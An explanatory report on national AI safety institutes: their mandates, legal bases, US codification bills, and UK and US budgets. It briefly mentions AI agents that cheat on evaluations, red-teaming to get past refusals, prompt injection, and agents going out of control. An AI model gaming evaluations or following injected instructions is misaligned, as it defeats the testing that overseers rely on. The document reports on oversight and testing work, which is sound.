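# National AI Safety Institutes: Mandates, Resources, Enforcement Powers and Effectiveness

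## What a national AI safety institute is and which countries have one

A national AI safety institute is a public body with technical staff whose main job is to test advanced AI systems and study their risks. The United Kingdom founded its institute in November 2023, and the United States announced one the same week. At least eleven governments now have such a body, counting the European Union as one. The names vary. The British body (UK AISI) has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025. The United States has renamed its institute twice, most recently in autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

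These bodies mostly test frontier models, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) takes its definition from the declaration that governments signed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, which refers to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because this definition is relative, a model that met it in 2023 no longer does, and the institutes always have new models to test.

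### Why governments wanted their own testers

In 2023, governments had to rely largely on the company that built a new AI model to learn whether it could help someone write malware or grow a pathogen. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered a week before the summit, Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, gave this as the reason for acting. He argued that only developers were testing the safety of their models, that even they did not always understand what the models could become capable of, that competition pushed them to build quickly, and that only governments could properly assess the risks to national security.

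Not all of these points are arguments for a state institute in particular. Any independent laboratory would address the concern about developers testing their own systems, and a few nonprofit groups had begun such testing in late 2022 and early 2023. The case for a public body rests on advantages that a nonprofit lacks. Araujo and colleagues point to access to sensitive information from other government agencies, and to leverage, since a company that refuses to cooperate with a government risks stricter enforcement later. They consider this leverage likely but did not measure it.

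Germany followed the same reasoning in 2026. dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had found software flaws, some unnoticed for decades, and that the German government at first had no access to the model. On 8 June the National Security Council decided to set up an institute. The digital minister said he wanted world-class experts who could test such models quickly.

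### What an evaluation is

An evaluation tests an AI system on tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves. A safety evaluation tests for dangerous abilities and tests the safeguards meant to block them.

To find out whether a model gives real help with a cyberattack, testers can build a practice network that resembles a company's, let the model type commands into it, and set it a goal, such as taking control of the whole network. They break the attack into steps beforehand, from scouting the machines to the final takeover, and record how far the model gets. They repeat the run from the start because a model does not act the same way every time. Asking the model for hacking advice provides little evidence, because its answer may be wrong, however fluent, or may be available in any textbook.

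UK AISI ran a test of this kind on Claude Mythos, using a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps on its own, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. One complete run is enough to show that the ability exists, but its reliability is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 7% to 65%. Success on a practice network is also limited evidence of success on a real one whose defenders notice the intruder and respond, unless the testers simulate the defenders as well.

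A failed run is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or may have it but refuse because its developer trained it to. So testers also try to get round the refusals, which is one form of red-teaming. *AI Safety Institute's approach to evaluations* (James, 2024) lists red-teaming among the methods in UK AISI's early guidance, along with automated capability tests, tests of AI agents (systems that take sequences of actions by themselves) and human uplift evaluations. In human uplift evaluations, which come closest to measuring "real help", two groups of people attempt the same task, one of them with the model, and the testers compare the results.

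A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model by an outside body before the developer releases it. The developer can still fix the model or hold it back at this stage, but does not have to. techUK (2024), a British trade association for technology companies, reported that UK AISI intended its results as early warnings, not as labels of "safe" or "unsafe", and that companies would still decide whether to release their systems.

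Access usually depends on a voluntary agreement, under which a developer lets an institute use its models and may withdraw that access without legal penalty. The testing deal at Bletchley was voluntary. Sunak thought that binding requirements would probably be needed eventually, but that governments should act quickly without waiting for laws, according to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*. Three years later, UK AISI still works under voluntary agreements. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes tests of the newest models in October 2026, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It also describes a letter from a month earlier, in which the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to the model Mythos 5.1.

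Binding power is legal authority to require something of a developer, with a penalty for refusal. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* draws a comparison with car safety, where the US highway safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. Most AI safety institutes can run tests too, but they must ask developers for access to the models. The exception is the EU AI Office, a part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models and can demand information and impose fines.

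### From a British taskforce to institutes on four continents

The institute model grew out of a temporary team. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned into the institute in November. The institute had a narrower job than the taskforce. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that it would continue the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while the work of finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capabilities would stay in the ministry.

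On 2 November 2023, the summit's second day, ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, backed joint safety testing; the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists them all. The United States set up its institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, after a presidential order on AI that autumn. Japan set up its own in February 2024. In the same month, UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, reported that it had begun pre-deployment testing.

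At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the same eleven governments that had backed testing at Bletchley agreed to form a network of institutes. Several of them did not yet have one. Singapore gave the role to a research centre it had opened in 2022. South Korea and Canada founded their institutes in November 2024, and France in January 2025. Australia announced one in November 2025. Germany did not act until June 2026 on a commitment that *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) traces to Seoul. India, which was not in the Seoul group, announced its institute on 30 January 2025, a day before France and shortly before the third summit, in Paris. The summits seem to have served as deadlines for some of these announcements, but not all. Kenya has agreed to join the network but has not given details of an institute.

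### The roster

Most of these bodies began without a statutory basis, which is an act of the legislature that creates a body or defines its tasks and so prevents a minister or president from abolishing it alone. The Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology established the British institute, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Established AI Safety Institute*. Its founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), is a policy paper that the minister presented to Parliament, not a bill that Parliament passed. When a new prime minister broke up that department in July 2026, he was able to move the institute to the Cabinet Office as part of a general reshuffle, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

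| Jurisdiction | Body | Founding date | Parent body | Legal basis at founding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute | 2 November 2023 | Cabinet Office; until July 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Ministerial decision |
| US | CAISSI | November 2023 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Executive decision, after a presidential order |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Government decision |
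| EU | EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | Decision of the European Commission, January 2024; the EU AI Act gave it statutory tasks later that year |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute (Digital Trust Centre) | June 2022; institute since May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Government designation of an existing centre |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Government decision |
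| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government decision |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced 30 January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | Ministerial decision |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | 31 January 2025 | Central government | Government decision |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Announced 25 November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Ministerial decision |
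| Germany | AISI Deutschland | Decided 8 June 2026, announced 31 August 2026 | For now, the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency | Decision of the National Security Council; permanent legal form still open |
| China | Chinese AI Safety Network | By September 2024 | None; a grouping of Chinese organisations | None known in 2024 |

The Chinese entry is doubtful. Some analysts treated the network as China's equivalent of an institute, but Araujo and colleagues found in 2024 that it had little government involvement and no website in Chinese. They could not tell whether the network had contributed to the projects on its English site or whether its members would have done them anyway.

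### The first wave, and what is left of it

The same researchers also made the first widely usable attempt to define an AI safety institute. In October 2024 they counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something similar, and grouped the UK, the US and Japan as a "first wave". These three institutes were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They did research, worked on standards and cooperated with other countries, and evaluations were part of all this work. The researchers left out the EU AI Office because it regulates, and had too little information to classify Singapore and Canada. They thought France might be the start of a second wave with more interest in innovation.

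They thought the narrow design was an advantage because a small body of specialists with no rules to enforce could attract good researchers and avoid bureaucracy and politics. Critics they cite argued that such institutes neglect questions such as bias or national competitiveness, overlap with existing standards bodies, and have close ties to companies that might affect their impartiality.

The "technical" grouping was loose from the start. Of the three institutes, only UK AISI had by then published substantial work on evaluations. The Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development, and planned to adopt tests its partners had developed.

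Two years on, the institutes' lack of regulatory powers has changed least. When the UK government set up UK AISI, it told Parliament that the institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation, and it still holds that position. In NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI describes its work in terms of voluntary agreements and voluntary standards. The institutes are also still mostly governmental, although Singapore's is in a university and India's works through a hub with academic and private partners. In Britain and the US, the institutes have been moving closer to the head of government. UK AISI is now in the prime minister's own part of central government, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October 2026 report that the administration plans to move three senior CAISSI officials to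 the White House.

The safety mandate has changed most. CAISI still tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but it now also assesses international competition in AI and guards American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reports that AISI Deutschland is to assess the opportunities AI models offer Germany as well as their risks. Araujo and colleagues had expected newcomers, particularly developing countries, to broaden their mandates in this way, but they did not foresee that a founding member of the first wave would go further than most newcomers.

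In Germany, too, the institute and the regulators overlap in practice. According to Pralle and colleagues, the institute's mandate is purely non-regulatory, and interest groups had asked for a body clearly distinct from the regulators so that developers would trust it. But two regulators currently form the institute's core, and one of them, the Federal Network Agency, is also the designated lead authority for enforcing the EU AI Act in Germany.

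## Legal basis and mandate

An institute's legal basis determines how long its mandate is likely to last, because whoever sets the mandate can usually rewrite it. The National Security Council decided to set up Germany's institute, and a later decision could undo that. A minister's decision created Britain's institute. The American center rests on executive orders and departmental directives, which a president or a commerce secretary can withdraw. South Korea's legislature wrote the country's institute into a statute, and only the legislature can remove it.

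### Britain: a minister's decision

UK AISI is part of a government department and is not a separate legal entity. The 2023 policy paper that launched it set out three functions: testing advanced models, doing basic safety research, and exchanging information with companies, researchers and other governments. The tests were to cover capabilities that could help people cause harm, effects on society, the security of AI systems and their safeguards, and the risk of people losing control of a system. Ministers could change this list without a vote in Parliament.

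In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then science secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In its announcement, the government emphasised serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team, run jointly with the Home Office, would study criminal misuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

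The cut was smaller than one might expect from the institute's new name, removing only part of the work on AI's effects on society. The institute kept studying loss of control, and later in 2025 it launched a fund for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

The institute moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, but some descriptions still give its old department. Others name the prime minister's office, which is close, because the Cabinet Office supports the prime minister.

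### The United States: orders and directives

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department and NIST tasks such as writing guidelines for testing models, but it did not mention an institute. Commerce created the US AI Safety Institute to do this work and announced it two days after the signing. *US AI Safety Institute codification (FAIIA vs. AIARA)* (2024), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, treats the order as the safety institute's authorization, which is true only indirectly.

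President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised this the year before, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). The revocation removed the presidential instructions but did not abolish the institute, which the commerce secretary could keep as a unit of NIST.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute and changed its mission in June 2025. Officials said that dropping "safety" from the name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. The table compares the six points of the center's current mission, as NIST publishes them, with the tasks the Commerce Department announced in November 2023.

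| Current mission (CAISSI, autumn 2026) | Nearest task at the founding (November 2023) |
|---|---|
| Guidelines for measuring and improving the security of systems; help for industry with voluntary standards | Standards for the safety, security and testing of models |
| Voluntary agreements with developers; unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons | Evaluation of the most advanced models; test environments in which researchers could study emerging risks and known impacts |
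| Assessments of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | None |
| Assessments of security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | None |
| Coordination with defense, energy, homeland security, science policy and intelligence agencies | None |
| Resistance to "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation; US dominance of international standards | None |
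| None | Standards for authenticating AI-generated content |

The text changed much more in 2025 than in 2026. Lutnick's June 2025 statement already had the six points in the left column. The current version replaces "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", and slightly changes the references to other parts of NIST. None of the six points contains the word "safety".

The text is less clear about how much the testing changed. A strict reading of "demonstrable risks" might exclude the risk that people will lose control of a later model, because testers can hardly demonstrate that in the way they can demonstrate that a model finds software flaws. The center seems to read the phrase more loosely, since its research blog covers AI agents that cheat on evaluations. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind most of the House bills on the center, said at a January 2026 hearing that it had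 "many of the same functions" under both administrations.

The White House added to the center's work in July 2025 with its AI Action Plan. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment notice from December 2025, counts seventeen assignments for the center in the plan. They cover AI security research, national security evaluations, analysis of global competition, measurement science, coordination between agencies, and voluntary standards. For example, the center is to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, check Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions, and bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare evaluation methods.

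The taskings have little legal weight. The plan presents them as recommended policy actions and cannot appropriate money for them, and a later plan could drop them. They have still shaped the center's work. The notice lists work on prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and on whether benchmarks are statistically valid, but also on measuring foreign political bias in models. The uplift studies it mentions measure how much AI raises productivity, unlike those in UK AISI's early guidance, which measured how much AI helps with dangerous tasks.

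A directive can also affect the center's agreements with companies. The center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the center had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect the secretary's directives and the Action Plan. At the end of that month, NIST also removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, which started in 2024 with about 200 industry partners. According to The National, NIST said the group would now focus on "AI innovation and adoption" and continue only some of its previous work.

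The center's latest name followed an executive order of late September 2026 that directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" "to the maximum extent permitted by law", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By 12 October the center was called CAISSI. The new term did not widen its mandate. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the order defines "Super Intelligence" as the same technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, and it covers official communications and other non-statutory documents. A president cannot reword a statute by executive order, so a name set in law by Congress would have stayed.

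### Whether the center is still part of NIST

The Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (November 2026) calls CAISSI "an independent division of the Commerce Department". If that were literally true, the center would have left NIST at some point in 2026.

The rest of the evidence indicates that the center has a parent institute and so is not organisationally independent. NIST described the center as working "within NIST" in December 2025, placed it there again in May 2026, and still hosts its website. The same Associated Press article says that the head of the center's "parent institute" is also the center's acting director. That person is Arvind Raman, and Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) says he leads the Commerce Department office that oversees the center.

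CAISI is most likely still a unit of NIST, and "independent" was probably a loose description. Some of its officials now report informally to the White House, which changes who directs them day to day but does not by itself move the center out of NIST. However, no statute on the center would have prevented the Commerce Department from moving it.

### South Korea: a statute with "may" in it

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024, and the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later. The act took effect in January 2026. Article 12 provides for an AI safety research institute and lists its work: analysing risks, studying safety policy, developing evaluation criteria and methods, researching safety technology and standards, cooperating with other countries, and supporting efforts to make AI systems safe.

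Under the article, the science minister "may" operate such an institute but is not required to. A minister could not remove tasks from the list without going back to the legislature, but could probably let the institute close without breaking the law. The institute is still in a better position than UK AISI, because the minister has clear authority to run it and the legislature has set its purpose.

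### The American bills

Members of Congress have tried since 2024 to write the American center into statute. Two bills from that year proposed different terms. The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act would have given it a testbed program and up to 30 specially appointed staff until 2035, but no money. The House's AI Advancement and Reliability Act would have allowed 15 such staff until 2029 and provided $10 million for one year. It would also have prohibited any government from regulating a company using information that the company had supplied.

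The Future of Life Institute slightly preferred the Senate bill because it gave fuller directions for the safety institute's work. It also objected to the prohibition in the House bill, arguing that the government should be free to act if a test revealed an urgent danger. The argument for the prohibition is that developers supply the information voluntarily and may supply less if regulators can use it against them. Neither bill became law.

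Four bills or drafts from 2026 would codify the center. H.R. 9363 and the AI Security and Innovation Act are the same bill (House Science Committee, *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*), though they sometimes appear as separate proposals.

| Proposal | What it would fix about the center | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | Existence; evaluations of American and competitors' systems; a director whom the commerce secretary appoints | Introduced 26 February 2026; the Great American AI Act draft takes in its text |
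| American Leadership in AI Act (House, H.R. 8516) | A center in NIST, with safety among its purposes, if money is available | Introduced 27 April 2026; referred to seven committees |
| Great American AI Act (House draft) | Existence, a place in Commerce outside NIST, and a role in licensing private auditors | Published 4 June 2026 for comment; later split into separate bills |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House, H.R. 9363) | A center in NIST, a director, a list of duties and a voice in White House discussions, for five years | Committee approval 25 June 2026; no House vote by mid-September |

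The Senate bill covers standards and research more broadly than the other two introduced bills. Two Democrats and two Republicans sponsor it, and the Senate Commerce Committee passed a version of it by voice vote in 2024. According to MeriTalk, the bill would codify the center, set up prize competitions, require science agencies to publish at least 20 datasets, and create an alliance on AI standards that excludes China unless it meets trade conditions. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes how the House draft adopted the Senate bill's provisions on the center.

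Of the two House bills, only the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), which Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced, names the "safety" of AI systems as part of the center's purpose. But its guarantee is weaker, because the director of NIST would have to establish the center only "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the text lists activities that the center "may" carry out.

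H.R. 9363 is more definite. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), in its 22 June version, would give the commerce secretary 60 days to establish the center in NIST and three months to appoint a director. The director would have to set up a process for voluntary agreements, evaluate American and adversary systems, and support voluntary standards. These duties largely match what the center does now, with three notable differences. The bill would let the center conduct both classified and unclassified evaluations. It would also let the center share information and exchange staff with similar institutes outside adversary countries, and it has no clause about resisting foreign regulation. Finally, it would require the White House to include the director in any interagency discussion of AI policy.

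Other clauses would make the center's limits permanent. The bill gives the director no regulatory or enforcement authority. It also brings back the cap of 15 specially appointed experts and the 2024 prohibition on using a company's information to regulate it. The duties mention misuse, tampering, data leaks and jailbreaks but not loss of control, although the director could take up other subjects.

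The bill also lets the executive branch decide which models most of the duties apply to. Within 180 days, NIST would have to publish a definition of these "covered" systems, after coordinating with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and the federal cybersecurity agency. The director could update this definition at any time. A narrow definition would shrink the center's job without any change in the law.

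The body's proposed name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, would be its fourth since 2023. The last page of the text still uses the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, met more opposition. It would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reported that this provision had "all but killed" the draft's chances in the current Congress.

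The draft's sponsors then split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the pieces had reached the House floor, and that Obernolte thought they could be recombined for a vote in December. The draft's rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee in July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been reworking that bill and may go ahead without Obernolte.

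Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so they will decide which bills come back. Codification has had support from both parties so far, so it has a better chance of returning than the more disputed parts of the package.

### What a statute would protect

Supporters of codification mostly argue that it would provide continuity. Obernolte said in January that it was unhealthy for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". The Future of Life Institute argued in 2024 that a statute would let the institute take on long research projects without fear of losing its executive authorization halfway through. Two months later the institute lost the executive order behind it but kept operating. This is only one case, and a future president might go further, but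 it suggests abolition has not been the main danger so far.

Transformer reports that the administration has since "sidelined" the center without threatening to close it, and gives examples from 2026. In April the White House removed a new director after four days. In May the Commerce Department took a page about the center's testing agreements off its website. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, and the center had little influence on the decision to restrict exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

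H.R. 9363 would have prevented few of these events. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the bill sets no fixed term and no conditions for dismissal, so the removal in April could have gone ahead. The director "may" release an evaluation but would not have to. The bill does not require the department to keep the agreements on its website. The bill could have affected the export decision, because the director would have been entitled to take part in White House discussions on AI policy and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council, though officials could still have ignored the advice.

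If a statute had named the US institute and listed its duties, Lutnick could not have changed the name or removed any of the duties on his own. He could still have chosen which duties to emphasise.

A statute does not guarantee funding, because Congress sets how much an agency may receive in one law and provides the money in another. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year, but later Congresses could appropriate less. The center would also need a new law to keep its statutory basis after five years.

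How firmly a statute secures a body's existence and tasks depends on its wording. The strongest wording uses "shall", lists the body's duties and sets no end date. South Korea's act lists duties but lacks the "shall". H.R. 8516 makes the center's existence depend on appropriations, and H.R. 9363 uses "shall" and lists duties but expires.

A statute can also set a narrower mandate than its supporters want. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the January hearing that he favoured codification but wanted the center to focus on standards. If Congress wrote that preference into law, the center would be more secure but might lose some of its testing work.

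UK AISI has no statutory basis, yet Transformer judges that it has more influence in its own government than the American center has in Washington, partly because of its close links with other agencies and its staff who also advise the prime minister. This is only a rough test of whether legal status brings influence, because UK AISI also has much more money and works in a different system of government. It does show that an institute can become influential without a statute, though a statute might help it stay influential.

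Congress could also pass H.R. 9363, which would give the center a statutory basis for its voluntary tests, but assign mandatory reviews to another agency. A bill that two House members introduced on 10 November 2026 would require developers to submit certain models for government review before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency would conduct those reviews.

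## Budgets set against tasks

Press reports from 2026 give the funding of Britain's institute as £66 million, £240 million or £360 million, and that of the American center as $10 million or $15 million. The figures differ largely because some cover one year and others several, and some leave out a loan. Only annual figures allow a fair comparison between countries, or between an institute's funding and its tasks.

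### Britain: a four-year plan and an addition

The Treasury sets each British department's total budget for several years at a time in a spending review. The department divides it among its programmes, and Parliament approves the money each year. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) fixed day-to-day budgets until 2028/29 and capital budgets until 2029/30. The government counts most research spending as capital, which is probably why UK AISI's plan runs to 2029/30.

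UK AISI was still part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) at that point. In April 2025, DSIT (2025) allocated it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26, which ended in March 2026. That October, DSIT (2025) published its planned funding for the institute for the four years after 2025/26, which was £60 million a year, or £240 million in total.

The government announced the £240 million more than once, so it can look like several sums. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported it as part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and a later DSIT press release listed it among the department's research spending.

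The plan cut the institute's annual budget by 9%, although DSIT's overall research budget was due to grow faster than inflation. Of the nine programmes in the plan, only the institute and Britain's contribution to EU programmes were to receive less in 2026/27 than the year before. According to a footnote, the institute's money is to "maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about 16% less than £66 million did in 2025/26. DSIT warned that its figures were a guide, because it might move money between years or away from programmes that were not delivering.

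In October 2026 the government changed course and promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). techUK, a trade association that had asked for more funding for the institute, counts this as new money in *Budget Bytes* (2026).

The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million covers, though it did for some other items in the same package, such as £23 million over three years for an institute on the economics of AI. If the money were spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, UK AISI's budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year, which would pay for permanent staff. If the institute had to spend it all in one year, its budget would reach £180 million and then fall back to £60 million, which would suit one-off purchases such as computing equipment.

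The £360 million figure comes from a May 2026 New York Times report, which The Indian Express republished. The report gives no breakdown. The figure cannot be the sum of the four-year plan and the October addition, although they also total £360 million, because the government announced the addition five months after the report appeared.

The £360 million figure may be a total from the institute's founding until 2030. Official allocations from 2025/26 to 2029/30 come to £306 million, which would leave £54 million for the period before April 2025. But hey.paris, a personal blog, says the government initially invested £100 million. Both amounts could be right if the institute spent only part of the £100 million before April 2025, but this is a guess.

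### The United States: appropriations and a loan

An authorization is a law that permits a level of spending, and an appropriation is a law that provides the money. In practice, an agency can receive an appropriation without an authorization. The American center has no authorization of its own, but Congress has appropriated money for it every year since 2024. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the center received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September, and in each of the two years before.

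Transformer's estimate of about $15 million for 2026 includes $5 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that finances agencies' technology projects. That is half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Agencies normally repay at least part of such loans out of later budgets, so the loan is worth less to the center than an appropriation of the same size.

The 2027 fiscal year began in October 2026. *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*, an entry on the bill-tracking website Amendment, describes a stopgap measure that the House passed in July to continue the previous year's funding. Such measures usually keep an agency's funding close to its old level, which for the center would be $10 million.

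The center's $10 million budget is a very small part of the bill that funds it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion for the departments and agencies in that bill, or about $8,000 for every dollar that goes to the center. Congress could easily afford to give the center several times as much, but the center would have to compete for the money with the census, weather satellites and law enforcement.

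### Annual figures

Canada's federal budget of April 2024 set aside C$50 million for a safety institute, out of C$2.4 billion for AI, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?* The money covers five years, an average of C$10 million a year, though a new body often spends less in its first year.

Australia committed A$29.9 million when it announced its institute in November 2025. The account on hey.paris does not state how many years the money covers. Australian budgets usually project spending four years ahead, and over four years the commitment would be about A$7.5 million a year, or half the American center's budget. If the money were for a single year, Australia would be spending more than the United States.

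The table converts pounds at about $1.34, based on Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gives £120 million as $161 million. The Canadian and Australian conversions are approximate.

| Institute | Period | Amount per year | In US dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 2025/26 | £66 million | $89 million | DSIT |
| UK AISI | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million, before the additional £120 million | $80 million | DSIT |
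| US center | Fiscal 2024 and 2025 | $10 million | $10 million | FedScoop |
| US center | Fiscal 2026 | $15 million, including $5 million from a loan | $15 million | Transformer |
| Canada | Five years from 2024 | C$10 million on average | About $7 million | Schwartz Reisman Institute, for the total |
| Australia | Not stated | A$7.5 million, if the total covers four years | About $5 million | hey.paris, for the total |

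An institute inside a larger organisation may also use that organisation's buildings, computers and administrators without paying for them, in which case its own budget would understate its resources. This could apply to Singapore's institute, which is in a university, South Korea's, which is in a state research institute, and the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

### Comparing Britain with the United States

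Two press comparisons of the budgets differ only in whether the American figure includes the loan. In September 2026, an opinion piece in Mint compared UK AISI's £66 million a year with $10 million for the American center. At $1.34 to the pound, £66 million is about $89 million, or nearly nine times as much. Two months earlier, Transformer had written that UK AISI had almost six times the center's funding, which matches $89 million divided by $15 million.

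Both also appear to use the British budget for 2025/26. With the £60 million planned for 2026/27, the ratios fall to about eight and just over five. The October addition will raise them. If it brings UK AISI to £100 million a year, the British budget will be about thirteen times the American appropriation.

The New York Times report compares a British figure of £360 million, or about $480 million, with the roughly $10 million that the American center receives in a year. The British figure must cover several years, because no annual allocation comes close to it, so the resulting ratio of 48 to 1 could mislead readers.

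Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the center. It has almost six times the money, and so up to twice as much per employee, which leaves more for computing, grants and outside specialists.

Neither budget covers everything its government spends on the risks of advanced AI. Britain's October package included £165 million for biosecurity and £70 million for a centre that will look for software flaws in critical infrastructure. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go out of control. In the United States, security agencies and national laboratories do related work with their own money.

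### Seventeen assignments on $10 million

If the American center divided its $10 million appropriation equally among its seventeen assignments from the AI Action Plan, each would receive about $590,000 a year, or about $880,000 including the loan.

DSIT (2026) reports that UK AISI has grown to more than 100 technical staff. The institute's £66 million budget therefore comes to at most £660,000 (about $885,000) per technical employee, and that amount also has to cover all its other costs. On this rough measure, the center has about as much money for a whole assignment as UK AISI has for one technical employee.

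The assignments differ in cost, so the average overstates the problem for some and understates it for others. Bringing researchers together twice a year is cheap, while testing every new frontier model for national security risks is a continuous job. Some of the work also overlaps, since a good method for testing AI agents helps with several assignments. But the calculation leaves no money for the center's other duties, such as helping industry with voluntary standards.

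### Why the bill stopped at $20 million

Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of H.R. 9363, told a hearing in July 2026 that the center would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year", five times what his bill would authorize. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed at the same hearing that the center could use more resources, but did not say how much.

The bill stayed at $20 million because of a House procedural rule. Two people familiar with the discussions told Transformer that an introduced bill may not allocate more to an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The ceiling for the center is currently $20 million. Such a rule stops the committees that write policy from promising money appropriators do not intend to provide. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million, perhaps because nobody had formally introduced it and the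 ceiling applies only to introduced bills.

According to Transformer, the rule stopped amendments for more money in committee before anyone formally introduced them. But FedScoop reports that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million and then withdrew it, saying it was not yet possible to know exactly what the center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. Members of Congress sometimes offer an amendment to start a discussion and withdraw it before a vote, so the two accounts may describe the same events.

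In FedScoop's account of the hearing, Obernolte gave no breakdown of the $100 million figure. That omission and his uncertainty weaken the case for it. The bill would order a study of whether the center needs more money and more authority. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, told Transformer that $20 million would let the center do roughly what it does now, only "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

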